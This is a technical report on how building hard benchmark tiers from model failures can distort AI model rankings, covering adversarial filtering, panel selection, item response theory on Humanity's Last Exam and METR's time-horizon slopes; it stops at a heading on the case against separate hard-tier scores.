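The hard pages of OmniDocBench v1.6 came from a search for documents on which three parsers gave clearly different output. Many designers go further and build a hard tier from tasks that models failed, which makes the tier certain to be difficult for those models. If the same models are then ranked on it, this selection can change their order.

### Counting the same misses twice

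Suppose two equally good models, A and B, attempt 100 tasks. Both always solve 60 of them, and each solves the other 40 half of the time, at random, so each scores about 80. Suppose the hard tier is then defined as the 20 tasks that A missed. A's original answers score 0 out of 20 on this tier by definition, while B's score about 10, so A appears to be much worse than B at hard tasks.

If both models attempt the 20 tasks again, each solves about 10. A's rise from 0 to 10 is regression to the mean. A result picked for being extreme will usually be less extreme the next time, since luck was part of it. The tier really is harder than the whole benchmark (50% against 80%), but A is no worse at it than B. The same effect at the top of a leaderboard is called the winner's curse.

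Some misses are systematic, though. Suppose each model has a blind spot of ten difficult tasks that it never solves, and it solves two thirds of the other 30 difficult tasks. The two blind spots don't overlap, and both totals are still 80. The table gives the expected scores on the 20 tasks that A missed.

| | A's original answers | A on a retest | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All misses are luck | 0 | 10 | 10 |
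| Each model has a blind spot | 0 | 6.7 | 11.1 |

In the bottom row, A stays behind however often it repeats the test. But this doesn't mean A is worse at hard tasks, because if B's misses had defined the tier instead, B would be behind by the same amount. A low score on hard tasks chosen without looking at A's results would be evidence of a real weakness.

### Adversarial filtering in 2021

By 2021, many standard tests had become too easy for language models. One response was adversarial filtering, which removes the examples that a chosen model, the adversary, finds easy. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tests how this filtering affects model rankings. It uses four datasets and 18 models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. In two of the datasets, MNLI and SNLI, a model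 decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The other two contain multiple-choice questions that require common sense.

Their filter was a version of an algorithm called AFLite:

1. Train the adversary on a small part of the training data, then use it to convert every example into a list of numbers.
2. Draw many random subsets of the training examples and fit a simple classifier to the numbers in each subset.
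3. Let each classifier predict the labels of the test examples, and record the share of classifiers that get each example right.
4. Remove the test examples for which this share reaches a threshold. Remove the most predictable training examples in the same way.
5. Repeat with what remains until a round removes few training examples.

In most cases, the first round removed more than half of the test examples. For each adversary, Phang and colleagues then ranked all 18 models, which they had trained separately on the full training data, on the remaining examples.

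Stronger adversaries produced harder tests for nearly every model. On MNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary, a large DeBERTa model. With strong adversaries, scores on MNLI and SNLI fell to between about 35% and 45%, and the models ranked in a very different order than before filtering. On the common-sense questions, scores stayed well above chance and strong models still tended to rank above weak ones, but the exact order depended on the adversary.

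The narrow band explains part of the reshuffling. With three possible labels, guessing gives 33%. If a model knew some of the answers and guessed the rest, it would need to know about 18% of them to score 45%, and fewer than 3% to score 35%. Filtering also shrinks the test, which makes scores less precise. A score of 90% on 10,000 examples has a standard error of 0.3 points, while a score of 40% on 1,000 examples has a standard error of 1.5 points. Phang and colleagues themselves suggested that rankings should become more random when models guess on more of the examples.

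Models that shared a pretrained base with the adversary dropped several places, except for the weakest, which had little or no room to fall. None of them rose, so random noise doesn't explain the pattern. The tested copy and the filtering copy were trained separately after the shared base, so the drops didn't come from counting the same answers twice. Instead, both copies seem to have inherited the blind spot in the table.

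The same thing seems to happen when people write the difficult examples. In two rounds of the ANLI dataset, writers tried to produce examples that RoBERTa-Large would get wrong. Most models scored near chance on these examples, but RoBERTa-Large scored markedly below chance. Only a few such datasets existed, so Phang and colleagues drew no strong conclusion.

They also found a problem that affects every model. Five people had labelled each MNLI and SNLI example, and they agreed less about the examples that survived stronger adversaries. Some of those examples may be truly difficult, but others may be ambiguous or mislabelled, and a filter based on model errors can't tell them apart. Combining several adversaries would spread the penalty among more models, but it would still select the disputed examples.

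### What a vote costs

Designers now often filter questions with a panel of models, dropping any that too many of the models answer correctly. Each model's results therefore help determine which questions are kept. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proved that a panel member can't gain from its own effect on that selection.

In Li's illustration, a panel of four models keeps a question if fewer than half of them solve it. When exactly one of the other three solves a question, the panel keeps it only if member A fails, so A is marked wrong on the questions that stay and gets no credit for the ones it solves. If an outside model replaced A on the panel, some of the questions that A can solve might stay. A's score is therefore never higher when A is on the panel than when the outside model replaces it, provided that the designers use the same answers for filtering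 and scoring.

The published results of a benchmark from Taiwan are detailed enough to measure a disadvantage of this kind. In *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) began one of their two tests with 2,665 questions about everyday life in Taiwan and kept the 1,696 that at least one of seven models missed. They then repeated the selection without one of the models and scored that model on the resulting set. They give these figures for six of the seven models. We calculated the last two columns from their counts.

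| Model | Score on questions chosen without it | Questions that only it missed | Score on the published questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 75.4% | 17 | 74.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 61.3% | 63 | 59.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.3% | 97 | 53.1% |
| Nemotron Super | 56.1% | 53 | 54.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 54.2% | 74 | 51.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.9% | 191 | 46.9% |

Counting a model's own vote lowers Mistral Large's score by less than a point and Llama's by 6 points. Llama's score drops more because its vote adds 191 questions that it scores zero on.

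Dropping the 969 questions doesn't change the order within the panel, because all seven of its models answered them correctly. The order can change when an outside model joins. Qwen3.8-27B, which was not on the panel, scored 72.0% on the full set, behind Gemma 4 with 73.9%. On the published questions, both scored 59.0%. Huang and colleagues count this tie as evidence that the order survives the selection, but Gemma 4's lead of about 50 questions came entirely from the questions that the panel dropped.

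They also report that the first column ranks the models in the same order as the full set. Gemma 3 and Nemotron actually swap places there, although the two are only 0.2 points apart and each model has a slightly different set of questions.

Li looked for the same effect in existing benchmarks. On BigCodeBench, a programming test, panel members were also at a disadvantage when Li scored their answers to a differently formatted prompt that wasn't used in the filtering, so their misses were not all luck. When half of the panel came from one line of models, other models from that line that weren't on the panel were at a small disadvantage too.

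MMLU-Pro includes questions from an older test, MMLU, that were kept after filtering by a panel of models and a later review. Li compared how models ranked on these questions and on other MMLU questions of similar subject and difficulty. The order changed more than chance would explain, but mainly among models that were close to guessing and among descendants of Llama 2, whose family had half of the panel's votes. Li could not establish any reversal among the panel members and models unrelated to them. Newer models therefore show the same penalty as in 2021 for being related to the models used as a filter, but a panel seems to distort the ranking much less than a single strong adversary did.

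### From last place to first

Panels can also define a hard tier within a benchmark. Hua, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *LingLanMedBench*, tested 14 models on 13 kinds of task from traditional Chinese medicine. They calculated the difficulty of each question as

D = (1 − μ) + 0.5σ

where μ is the models' mean score on the question and σ measures how much their scores vary. The 400 questions with the highest D in each subtask form the hard tier.

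The σ term raises D for questions on which the models disagree. If σ is the standard deviation, as the symbol suggests, a question that one of the 14 models solves has D = 1.06 and counts as harder than a question that none solves, which has D = 1. But the paper calls σ the variance, which would give the question that one model solves D = 0.96 and make it count as easier. The choice affects how many questions in the hard tier can separate the models.

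Across all subtasks, the hard tier barely changes the ranking. We calculated a ρ of 0.97 between the models' average scores on the full set and on the hard tier. But the average hides large differences between subtasks:

| Subtask | Range of full scores | Range of hard scores | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing exam | 48.3–95.5% | 13.5–81.0% | 1.00 |
| Recognising the right treatment | 68.2–80.4% | 15.3–33.5% | −0.19 |

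In the treatment subtask, a model chooses the correct treatment principle from five options. GPT-OSS-20B ranks last of the 14 models across all 2,000 questions but first on the 400 hard ones. Qwen3-30B, the overall leader, beats it by 18 points on the other 1,600 questions but trails it by 10 points on the hard ones.

A lead of 10 points on 400 questions is about three standard errors, so chance in which questions were included is unlikely to explain it. A better explanation is that the hard questions were selected by what models get wrong. Random guessing among five options would score 20%, and twelve of the models score between 15.3% and 26.0% on the hard questions. Scores below 20% suggest that models often prefer the same wrong option. Seven of the 14 models belong to the Qwen3 family, so a question that they all get wrong has already been missed by half the models and is more likely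 to enter the hard tier. A model that makes different mistakes then scores relatively well on that tier, even if it makes many more mistakes overall.

Some of the answers counted as shared errors may be correct, since, as Hua and colleagues point out, the same symptoms can justify several treatments. Experts checked their questions, but the key is worth rechecking where most models agree on a different answer. GPT-OSS-20B's first place is weak evidence of skill with difficult cases unless the model also leads on hard questions selected using other models' errors.

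### Tiers that ignore the models' answers

Designers can avoid the circularity by setting the tiers from information other than model errors. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the taxonomy and answer key of its benchmark, Bio-VQA. For questions about identifying organisms, the easy tier is the third of the groups with the most images in a large public collection, and the hard tier is the third with the fewest. The tested models' answers cannot affect these tiers, but a beetle from a group with few images counts as hard even if its markings are unmistakable.

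For another part, in which models judge whether two photographs show the same animal, Rayeed and colleagues did use a model to find hard pairs, but it was not one of the 18 they tested. The hard pairs show either different animals that look alike or the same animal looking different. On these pairs, 17 of the 18 models scored below chance. Selecting items with an outside model can therefore also lower scores so far that a ranking means little.

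Difficulty labels assigned without using model results may not predict which questions models get wrong. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, labelled 406 questions about Indian financial regulation as easy, medium or hard by the number of reasoning steps they require. Accuracy fell from easy to medium and again from medium to hard for only three of twelve models. Three tiers can be ordered six ways, so about two of the twelve models would show this pattern even if the labels were unrelated to difficulty.

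The hard tier has 64 questions, so a score of 80% has a standard error of 5 points, and a small real decline could also go unnoticed. Pall treats the result as a flaw in the labels rather than a finding about the models. Because the tier may not be hard, a change of rank on it would be weak evidence that models rank differently on hard questions.

Human working time is a better guide to difficulty for agents in *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators. The benchmark has 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim across several applications. The paper counts a task as easy for humans if it takes a skilled person under 30 minutes, and hard if it takes over two hours. It counts a task as easy for agents if five models average more than 70% of the available credit, and hard if they average less than 30%.

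| Difficulty for humans | Easy for agents | Hard for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 11.1% | 44.4% |
| Medium | – | 57.4% |
| Hard | – | 76.3% |

The 11.1% is less dramatic than it looks because it represents one task out of nine. The only split of 108 tasks that matches all of these percentages is 9 easy, 61 medium and 38 hard. Agents also do badly on the whole benchmark. The best configuration completes 20.6% of the tasks, so few tasks of any length could count as easy for them.

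The right column is more informative. Tasks that take people longer are more often hard for agents, but the two hard tiers would still be quite different. By the same split, 39 of the 68 tasks that are hard for agents are not hard for humans. Some quick tasks require clicking on something that moves, such as a pop-up window that a person closes easily but that has shifted by the time an agent acts on its last screenshot.

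A rule that involves no models can also affect a ranking. WN18RR, a test of predicting relations between word meanings, leaves out 63% of the meanings that its source contains for those relations. When Li added them as possible answers, one of 15 pairs of models changed order on one accuracy measure but not on another.

### Which models define difficulty

Even outside models don't give a single, neutral order of difficulty. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, divided eight language models into two groups of four and ordered mathematics problems by the share of each group that failed them. On 500 problems from a collection called E2H-AMC, the two orders had a ρ of 0.85. On 500 from another collection, HARP, it was only 0.52. (These correlations compare orders of problems, not of models.)

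With only four models, each problem's failure rate can take just five values. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the difficulty order from all eight models would have a reliability of about 0.92 on E2H-AMC and 0.68 on HARP. Reaching 0.9 on HARP would take about 33 models. The problems in a hard tier based on a handful of models therefore depend partly on which models the designers had available.

However, noise doesn't account for most of the difference between models and people. The order from all eight models correlates only weakly with the human difficulty labels on HARP (ρ = 0.35). Correcting for noise in the models' order, while treating the human labels as exact, raises this only to 0.43.

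In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, the order of difficulty hardly changed when the researchers estimated it from a quarter of their models. This seems more reassuring, but some of the agreement comes from overlap, because they compared each subset with the full set of models, which includes the subset. In their other, stronger check, models that had played no part in estimating difficulty also did worse on the harder groups of questions.

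Broad difficulty tiers set using one model tend to carry over to others. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of English and Korean puzzles, adjusted its puzzle generator until Gemini 3 Flash scored 65–85% on easy puzzles, 40–60% on medium ones and 15–35% on hard ones. Accuracy also fell from tier to tier for 85% of the combinations of model and puzzle type, excluding models that solved almost nothing. This supports calling the hard tier hard, but not drawing fine distinctions between models on it, especially between Gemini 3 Flash and its rivals.

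The size of the hard tier also depends on how the panel's models are weighted. In *FinExam-10K*, the hard tier has 1,347 questions when all 17 models count equally and 1,727 when three groups of models are given equal weight.

### Making the comparison fairer

*FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), a test of finding software bugs, acknowledges that its difficulty scale is circular, because the scale depends on how many of three models crash each program and is then used to score the same three models. The simplest remedy is to define difficulty with models that are not being scored. These should come from different families, given the 2021 results for models related to the adversary. Phang and colleagues likewise recommend evaluating a wide range of models and not measuring difficulty with the adversary itself.

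When every available model is used to set the difficulty tiers, designers can exclude each model from setting its own. *FinExam-10K* bases each model's tiers only on the other 16, and Bao and colleagues also exclude the model they are studying. As a result, each model faces a slightly different hard tier, with between 1,505 and 1,679 questions in the Taiwanese example. Models from the same family also still affect the tiers, since leaving one Qwen3 model out of LingLanMedBench's panel, for example, would still leave six.

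Another option is to run every model twice, choose the hard tasks from the first run and score the second. In the example with models A and B, this removes the effect of luck but not of the blind spot. It also doesn't help with a model that always gives the same answers. Generating new tasks is better where possible. In *NOLLI*, a tier is a group of generator settings, so its designers can produce new hard puzzles that no model has failed.

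Setting tiers before any testing removes both problems, but someone has to check that the hard tier is hard. Results from outside models can be used for this check without determining which tasks belong in the tier. If Pall's labels had failed such a check before the main evaluation, there would have been time to revise them without favouring any of the twelve models.

Whichever method designers choose, they can repeat the comparison with a second definition of difficulty. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), a study of seven models that judge pairs of answers, has two hard sets. One contains the 245 of 2,092 pairs that at least one judge got wrong. Every judge was right about the rest, so the judges' order on these pairs must be the same as on all 2,092, and a ρ of 1 between the two would only reflect how the set was chosen.

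For the other set, a separate model made pairs harder by adding a small flaw to the better answer and correct details to the worse one. The judges' order can change on this set, but the rewriting also changes the content. Invented facts fall from 62% of the errors in the first set to 28% in the second, while reversed logic rises from 7% to 25%. A judge that ranks higher only on the second set may just be good at noticing reversed logic, so the two sets should have the same mix of errors before anyone compares the ranks.

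## Humanity's Last Exam and whether a single ability can explain the order

If AI models differed in only one ability, hard tasks would rank them in the same order as easy tasks, apart from chance. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, makes this claim precise. It uses a test-taker's ability and a question's difficulty to predict whether the test-taker will answer correctly. For a benchmark, the test-takers are AI models and the questions are tasks.

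### One ability gives one expected order

The simplest version, the Rasch model, puts the chance of success at

P = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the task's difficulty, on the same scale. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, a 73% chance if the task is one unit easier, and a 27% chance if it is one unit harder.

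The two-parameter version gives each task a discrimination, a, as well:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

When *a* is high, a small increase in ability turns a likely failure into a likely success, while a task with a low *a* barely separates strong models from weak ones. In both versions, a program searches for the abilities and task parameters that make the observed passes and failures most probable.

Suppose model A has more ability than model B. As long as a is positive, P rises with θ, so A has the better chance on every task. The expected score on a tier is the average of these chances, so A also has the higher expected score on every tier. With θ = 1 for A and 0.5 for B, A leads by 11 percentage points on a task with b = 0 and a = 1, by 6 on one with b = 2 and a = 0.5, and by 1 on one with b = 3 and a = 2. Difficulty and discrimination change the size of the lead, but A is always ahead. This also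 holds if the curves aren't logistic and differ between tasks, as long as more ability always means a better chance.

This holds for expected scores. Actual scores also contain luck, so the weaker model may still come out ahead on a small hard tier.

A wrong answer key can also break the rule, because stronger models are more likely to give the correct answer and be marked wrong. A tier built from tasks that the compared models failed can break it too. Without such faults, a rank change that would recur on new tasks must come from either a second ability or differences in how the models respond to difficulty.

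### How two models can cross

Models can respond differently to difficulty if each has its own slope k, so that P = σ(k(θ − b)). In this example, model A has θ = 1 and k = 2, model B has θ = 0.5 and k = 0.8, and the benchmark has three tiers of equal size.

| | Easy (b = 0) | Medium (b = 1) | Hard (b = 2) | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.41 |

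A has the higher aggregate score, but B is almost twice as likely to solve a hard task. A's success rate stays high up to a certain difficulty and then falls quickly, while B fails some easy tasks but its success rate falls slowly as difficulty rises. Their curves cross at b = 1.33, where k_A(θ_A − b) = k_B(θ_B − b). The curves of any two models with different slopes cross somewhere, but the crossing only matters if the benchmark has tasks on both sides of it.

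Even a lead as large as B's expected 11 points on the hard tier takes about 90 hard tasks to detect at two standard errors.

A second ability can produce the same numbers. Suppose the chance of success is σ(θ₁ + wθ₂ − b), where θ₂ might be the ability to keep track of a long task and w is how much a task depends on it. If w = b, so that harder tasks depend more on θ₂, then setting θ₁ = 2 and θ₂ = −1 for A, and θ₁ = 0.4 and θ₂ = 0.2 for B, reproduces every entry in the table. Pass rates by tier therefore aren't enough to distinguish a second ability from a model-specific slope. That would take tasks whose length and difficulty vary separately, such as long easy ones and short hard ones.

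### Twenty-nine models on the exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 expert-level questions from nearly 1,000 specialists in 50 countries. Its designers kept only questions that the language models of the time couldn't reliably answer. Leaderboards often give separate scores for its eight subject areas, as if each measured a different ability.

Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) tested that assumption in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*. They put the 513 text-only multiple-choice questions to 37 models and kept the 29 models that gave usable answers to at least 95% of the questions. All 29 failed the same 85 questions, so the researchers removed those and fitted the two-parameter model to the other 428.

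They then calculated four statistics that should reveal separate subject abilities. With only 29 models, the expected value of each statistic isn't obvious, so they simulated hundreds of datasets in which every answer depended on a single ability. They also simulated datasets with two or three subject abilities to see how often each statistic would detect them.

| Statistic | Real exam | Average with one ability | Detection rate if subject abilities correlate at 0.8 |
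|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the main variation in answers explained by subject | 3.5% | 3.1% | 79% |
| Extra similarity between questions on the same subject (Cohen's d) | 0.016 | 0.006 | 55–72% |
| Lowest correlation between ability in one subject and overall | 0.81 | 0.82 | 17–21% |
| Median ρ between the models' accuracies in two subjects | 0.43 | 0.68 | 26–31% |

In the simulated column, a single ability is enough to produce a correlation of 0.81 between ability in one subject and overall ability, given this many models and questions. A correlation of that size is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the subject measures something beyond overall ability.

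The first three statistics fit a single ability, but the last doesn't, since only 0.6% of the simulated one-ability datasets had a median ρ as low as 0.43. Accounting for all four tests, the probability of a result this extreme is still at most 2.4%. Sharma and colleagues conclude that one general reasoning factor dominates the exam and that small subject-specific differences remain possible. The median ρ matters most for rank stability because it's the only statistic that compares how different groups of questions rank the models.

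The results are hard to reconcile. A median of 0.43 is typical of subject abilities that correlate at 0.5 to 0.6, but when the correlation was 0.5, the first statistic detected the separate abilities in every simulated dataset. Perhaps the real abilities cut across subjects in a way that the simulations, which used two or three groups of subjects, didn't include.

The simulated models may also have been too easy to rank. Sharma and colleagues drew their abilities from a normal distribution with the same mean and spread as the real estimates. But the middle 80% of the real models fall in a narrow range, from −1.14 to −0.26, with two or three much stronger models above 0 and GPT-4o far below at about −1.8. If these outliers account for much of the spread, the simulated models in the middle would be further apart than the real ones, and their order would be more stable from subject to subject.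 Repeating the simulation with abilities clustered like the real ones would show whether the gap between 0.43 and 0.68 remains.

(GPT-4o's very low estimate may itself be partly a selection effect, because it dates from the time when the designers were removing questions that models could answer.)

### Estimated ability and raw accuracy

The 29 models rank similarly by estimated ability and by raw accuracy (ρ = 0.857). The squared rank differences add up to about 580, so a model's two ranks typically differ by four or five places.

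Both rankings use the same answers, but the two-parameter model gives more weight to questions with higher discrimination. Once the discriminations are fixed, a model's estimated ability depends only on the sum of the discriminations of the questions it solved. A hard question therefore counts no more than an easy one with the same discrimination, unlike in a difficulty-weighted score. The ρ of 0.857 compares two ways of scoring the whole exam, not results on hard questions with results on the whole exam. Under the Rasch model, where every question has the same discrimination, the two rankings would be identical.

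Some of the movement is probably noise in the weights. If a question separates the stronger models from the weaker ones almost perfectly, the best-fitting discrimination is infinite, and with only 29 models this can easily happen by chance. Between 14% and 26% of the questions had discrimination estimates above 5, depending on where the program started its search. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* fitted the simpler Rasch model to far more data, with results from at least 4,354 models on each of its six datasets.

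### Precision at the top

Item response theory also estimates how precisely a test measures a model at each level of ability. The quantity is called test information:

I(θ) = Σ a²P(1 − P)

The standard error of an ability estimate is about 1/√I. A question is most informative when a model has an even chance of solving it, because P(1 − P) is largest there. With a = 1.5, a question adds 0.56 to I for a model whose ability matches its difficulty, but only 0.10 for a model two units stronger, which almost always solves it.

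On the exam's multiple-choice questions, information peaks at θ = −0.35, where most of the 29 models are, and drops sharply above 0, where the two or three strongest are. The order of the leaders is therefore less certain than the order in the middle. Half of the questions have an estimated difficulty above 0.41, but hard questions with low discrimination do little to separate the strongest models.

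The exact shape of this curve is uncertain. Sharma and colleagues capped discriminations at 5, and one question at the cap can contribute as much information as eleven questions with the median discrimination of 1.49. The curve therefore depends heavily on the questions whose discrimination is hardest to estimate, and its peak moved when the program started from different values. The fit can also only show sharp separation at ability levels where there are models, which probably explains part of the match between the peak and the abilities of the models tested.

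The subject breakdown suggests that engineering questions could help rank the strongest models. They provide 69.1% of their information above θ = 0, compared with about 41% for mathematics and for the humanities and social sciences, but only 18 of the 428 questions are in engineering.

### General ability across benchmarks

Larger studies of several benchmarks also find a strong general ability and differences it can't explain. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures using over 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking based on six benchmarks. One structure had a single general ability, and another, called a bifactor model, added a separate ability for each benchmark.

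They tested how well each structure predicted held-out answers, measured by the probability that a correct answer gets a higher prediction than a wrong one. The single-ability structure scored 0.90 and the bifactor model scored 0.95. A structure with six unrelated abilities also scored 0.95, but it fit the correlations between benchmarks worse, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. Many of the 4,000 models are variants of a few base models, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

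*Agent Evaluation Reliability* splits the variation in agents' results into components. For each benchmark, it models the log-odds of success (the number that σ turns into a probability) as a sum of random effects for the task, the model, the scaffold and each pair of these. The model-by-task effect allows a model to be unexpectedly good or bad at a particular task. Its contribution to the noise in a ranking is its variance divided by the number of tasks, so it averages out on a long test.

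Another component is a model's advantage on a whole benchmark, which doesn't average out with more tasks from the same benchmark. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raises the projected reliability of the model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75, so lasting differences between benchmarks account for much of the uncertainty.

The component of performance that carries over between benchmarks is still useful for ranking models. Its ranking agreed with those from four outside benchmarks at an average τ of 0.789, compared with 0.463 for a ranking by plain average score. Each comparison included only 6 to 20 models.

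Both studies provide evidence of more than one ability across different kinds of tasks, but neither tests whether hard and easy tasks of the same kind rank models differently. If some models' performance fell more steeply with difficulty than others', the second study would count that difference as part of its model-by-task effect, which treats a model's deviations from expected performance on different tasks as independent. But a model's deviations on hard tasks would then mostly go in the same direction, so they wouldn't average out within a hard tier.

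### METR's slopes

METR fits a separate slope for every model. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, at which it should succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it should succeed four times in five. METR (2026), in a March analysis of its modelling assumptions, gives the formula as

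P = σ(β(log h − log t))

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is its slope. This is the crossing example again, with log h as the ability, log t as the difficulty and β as k. The 80% horizon follows from the other two numbers:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

A model with h = 4 hours and β = 0.5 has an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. A model with h = 2 hours and β = 1 has an 80% horizon of 30 minutes, so it ranks below the first model at 50% but above it at 80%. If all models had the same slope β, the rankings at 50% and 80% would always match.

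METR's results from August 2025 appear to contain a real case. In *tdko's Shortform*, the forum user tdo (2025) relayed three models' horizons at 50% success. At 80% success, the post gave 25 minutes for GPT-5 and 20 minutes for the previous best models, o3 and Claude Opus 4. Grok 4 wasn't among the previous best, so its 80% horizon must have been shorter than 20 minutes. The slopes below follow from the formula.

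| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Slope β |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.81 |
| Grok 4 | 1 h 50 min | under 20 min | under 0.81 |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.91 |

Grok 4 has a longer time horizon than o3 at a 50% success rate and a shorter one at 80%. But its 50% horizon is only 20% longer, and METR (2026), in a January note on the limits of time horizons, put the usual error bars at about a factor of two in each direction. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because models tend to do well or badly on the same tasks, but METR still advises against reading much into gaps of 10% or 20%. The figures also predate March 2026, when METR removed a penalty that had made every curve slightly too flat.

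The estimated slopes can also mislead. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes fails tasks that should be trivial for it, which flattens its fitted curve. When METR changed all the model's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 50% estimate was already very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours.

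METR then tested whether giving each model its own slope improved predictions. It left out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicted each model's results on that family from the rest. Using a single slope for all models gave better predictions than using separate slopes or any other curve METR tried. Pulling the separate slopes towards their average kept improving the predictions until the slopes were all equal.

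*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same result with 228 tasks and 26 models. A shared slope predicted better than separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy. This is decent evidence against large, lasting crossings on METR's tasks. It doesn't prove that the slopes are equal, because the noise from estimating 26 slopes could outweigh the predictive benefit of capturing small real differences. One unusual model could also go unnoticed among the other 25.

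Nguyen and Fithian improved the predictions further by letting difficulty rise unevenly with the time a task takes humans, using the same curve for every model. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI models. If the same is true of SWE-bench Verified, tasks on either side of its 15-minute boundary hardly differ in difficulty for the agents. The order of the models would still be the same at every task length, because they all share the curve.

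Estimates for the strongest models are the least precise. METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable on this set of tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

### Testing for a model-specific slope

The most direct test is a logistic regression on the result of every attempt:

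log-odds of success = θₘ + uᵢ + wₘᵢ − (β + vₘ)dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the difficulty of task i, θₘ is the ability of model m, and β is the average slope. The model-by-difficulty interaction, vₘ, is the amount by which model m's slope differs from the average. If all the vₘ are zero, the expected order of the models is the same at every difficulty.

The regression is "mixed" because it treats some terms as random draws and estimates how much they vary. One of these, uᵢ, is how much harder or easier a task is for all models than predicted from dᵢ. The other, wₘᵢ, is a model's luck or skill specific to one task.

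Leaving out these two terms would greatly overstate the test's certainty when models attempt each task several times. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts in METR's data were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if success depended only on the model and how long the task takes a human. Eight attempts at one task therefore give much less information than one attempt at each of eight tasks. If a regression counted them equally, a few odd tasks could easily produce a false slope.

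To avoid circularity, the difficulty values should come from outside the comparison, for example from human working times.

A single ability can also produce an interaction if hard tasks have lower discrimination. On Humanity's Last Exam, engineering has the highest median difficulty (1.65) and the lowest median discrimination (0.77), while computer science has a difficulty of about 0.10 and a discrimination of 2.63. If two models were half a unit apart in ability, the gap in their log-odds would be about 1.3 on a typical computer science question and 0.4 on a typical engineering one. The regression above would give the stronger model a steeper slope, although it remains ahead on both. To rule this out, the regression should let the gaps between all models shrink or grow together as difficulty changes before testing for individual slopes.

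A real interaction between model and difficulty doesn't always change the order, because the performance curves of two models with different slopes may cross at a difficulty that no task in the benchmark reaches. A buyer needs the predicted order on the hard tier and its uncertainty, which a significant interaction alone doesn't provide.

### Simulating ρ under a single ability

A published ρ between a hard tier and the aggregate needs a baseline, and simulation can provide one much as it did for the exam's subjects:

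1. Fit a model with one ability to the results on all tasks.
2. Use the fitted chances of success to generate a new pass or fail for every model on every task.
3. Rank the simulated models on the hard tier and on the aggregate, and calculate ρ.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and see how often the simulated ρ is as low as the real one.

If the real ρ is lower than 95% of the simulated values, luck in the answers is unlikely to explain it. The simulation accounts for attenuation, ties, range restriction and part-whole overlap together, as long as it uses the same roster, numbers of tasks and rule for ties as the real comparison. If the designers used the models' results to choose the hard tier, the simulation must reselect that tier from the simulated results in each round.

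Estimated abilities vary more than true ones because they include noise. A simulation that uses the estimates directly therefore makes the models too easy to rank, and its values of ρ are too high. An ordinary ρ from the real data can then look suspiciously low. Shrinking the estimates towards their mean before simulating reduces this problem.

An observed ρ inside the simulated range doesn't establish that there is only one ability, because the test can be weak. In Sharma and colleagues' simulations with 29 models, a test using the median ρ between subjects detected two or three subject abilities in fewer than a third of the datasets when the abilities correlated at 0.8, and in about one in seven when they correlated at 0.9. A comparison of ten or twelve models on a small hard tier would usually miss differences of that size.

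## Proposals to report hard-condition performance separately

The hard-tier score would be useful to buyers even if a single ability explained every ranking, because an aggregate score can rank two models correctly without showing whether the better one solves 30% or 70% of hard tasks. Treating the hard-tier score as a measure of a separate capability is a stronger claim that requires its own evidence.

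### The case for a separate figure

Tier scores let readers apply their own weights. In the two-model example near the start of this report, A led B by half a point because most of the tasks were easy. Based on the same tier scores, a company whose own work is 20% easy, 30% medium and 50% hard should expect a success rate of 45% from A and 59% from B. The company couldn't calculate these rates from the aggregate scores alone.

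Averaging also lets easy successes offset hard failures. *Position* (Gilda and Gilda, 2026) gives the example of a model that scores 0.92 for reasoning, 0.95 for fluency, 0.88 for coherence and 0.41 for factuality. Its mean is a respectable-looking 0.79, although a fluent, coherent answer is of little use if it is false.

Results on the hard tier may matter most when the leading models are nearly tied, because strong models solve most easy tasks and so differ little on them. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) had a language model write questions from textbooks at three levels of difficulty. The easy and medium questions barely separated the models in early trials, so the researchers kept only the hard ones.

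### The case against

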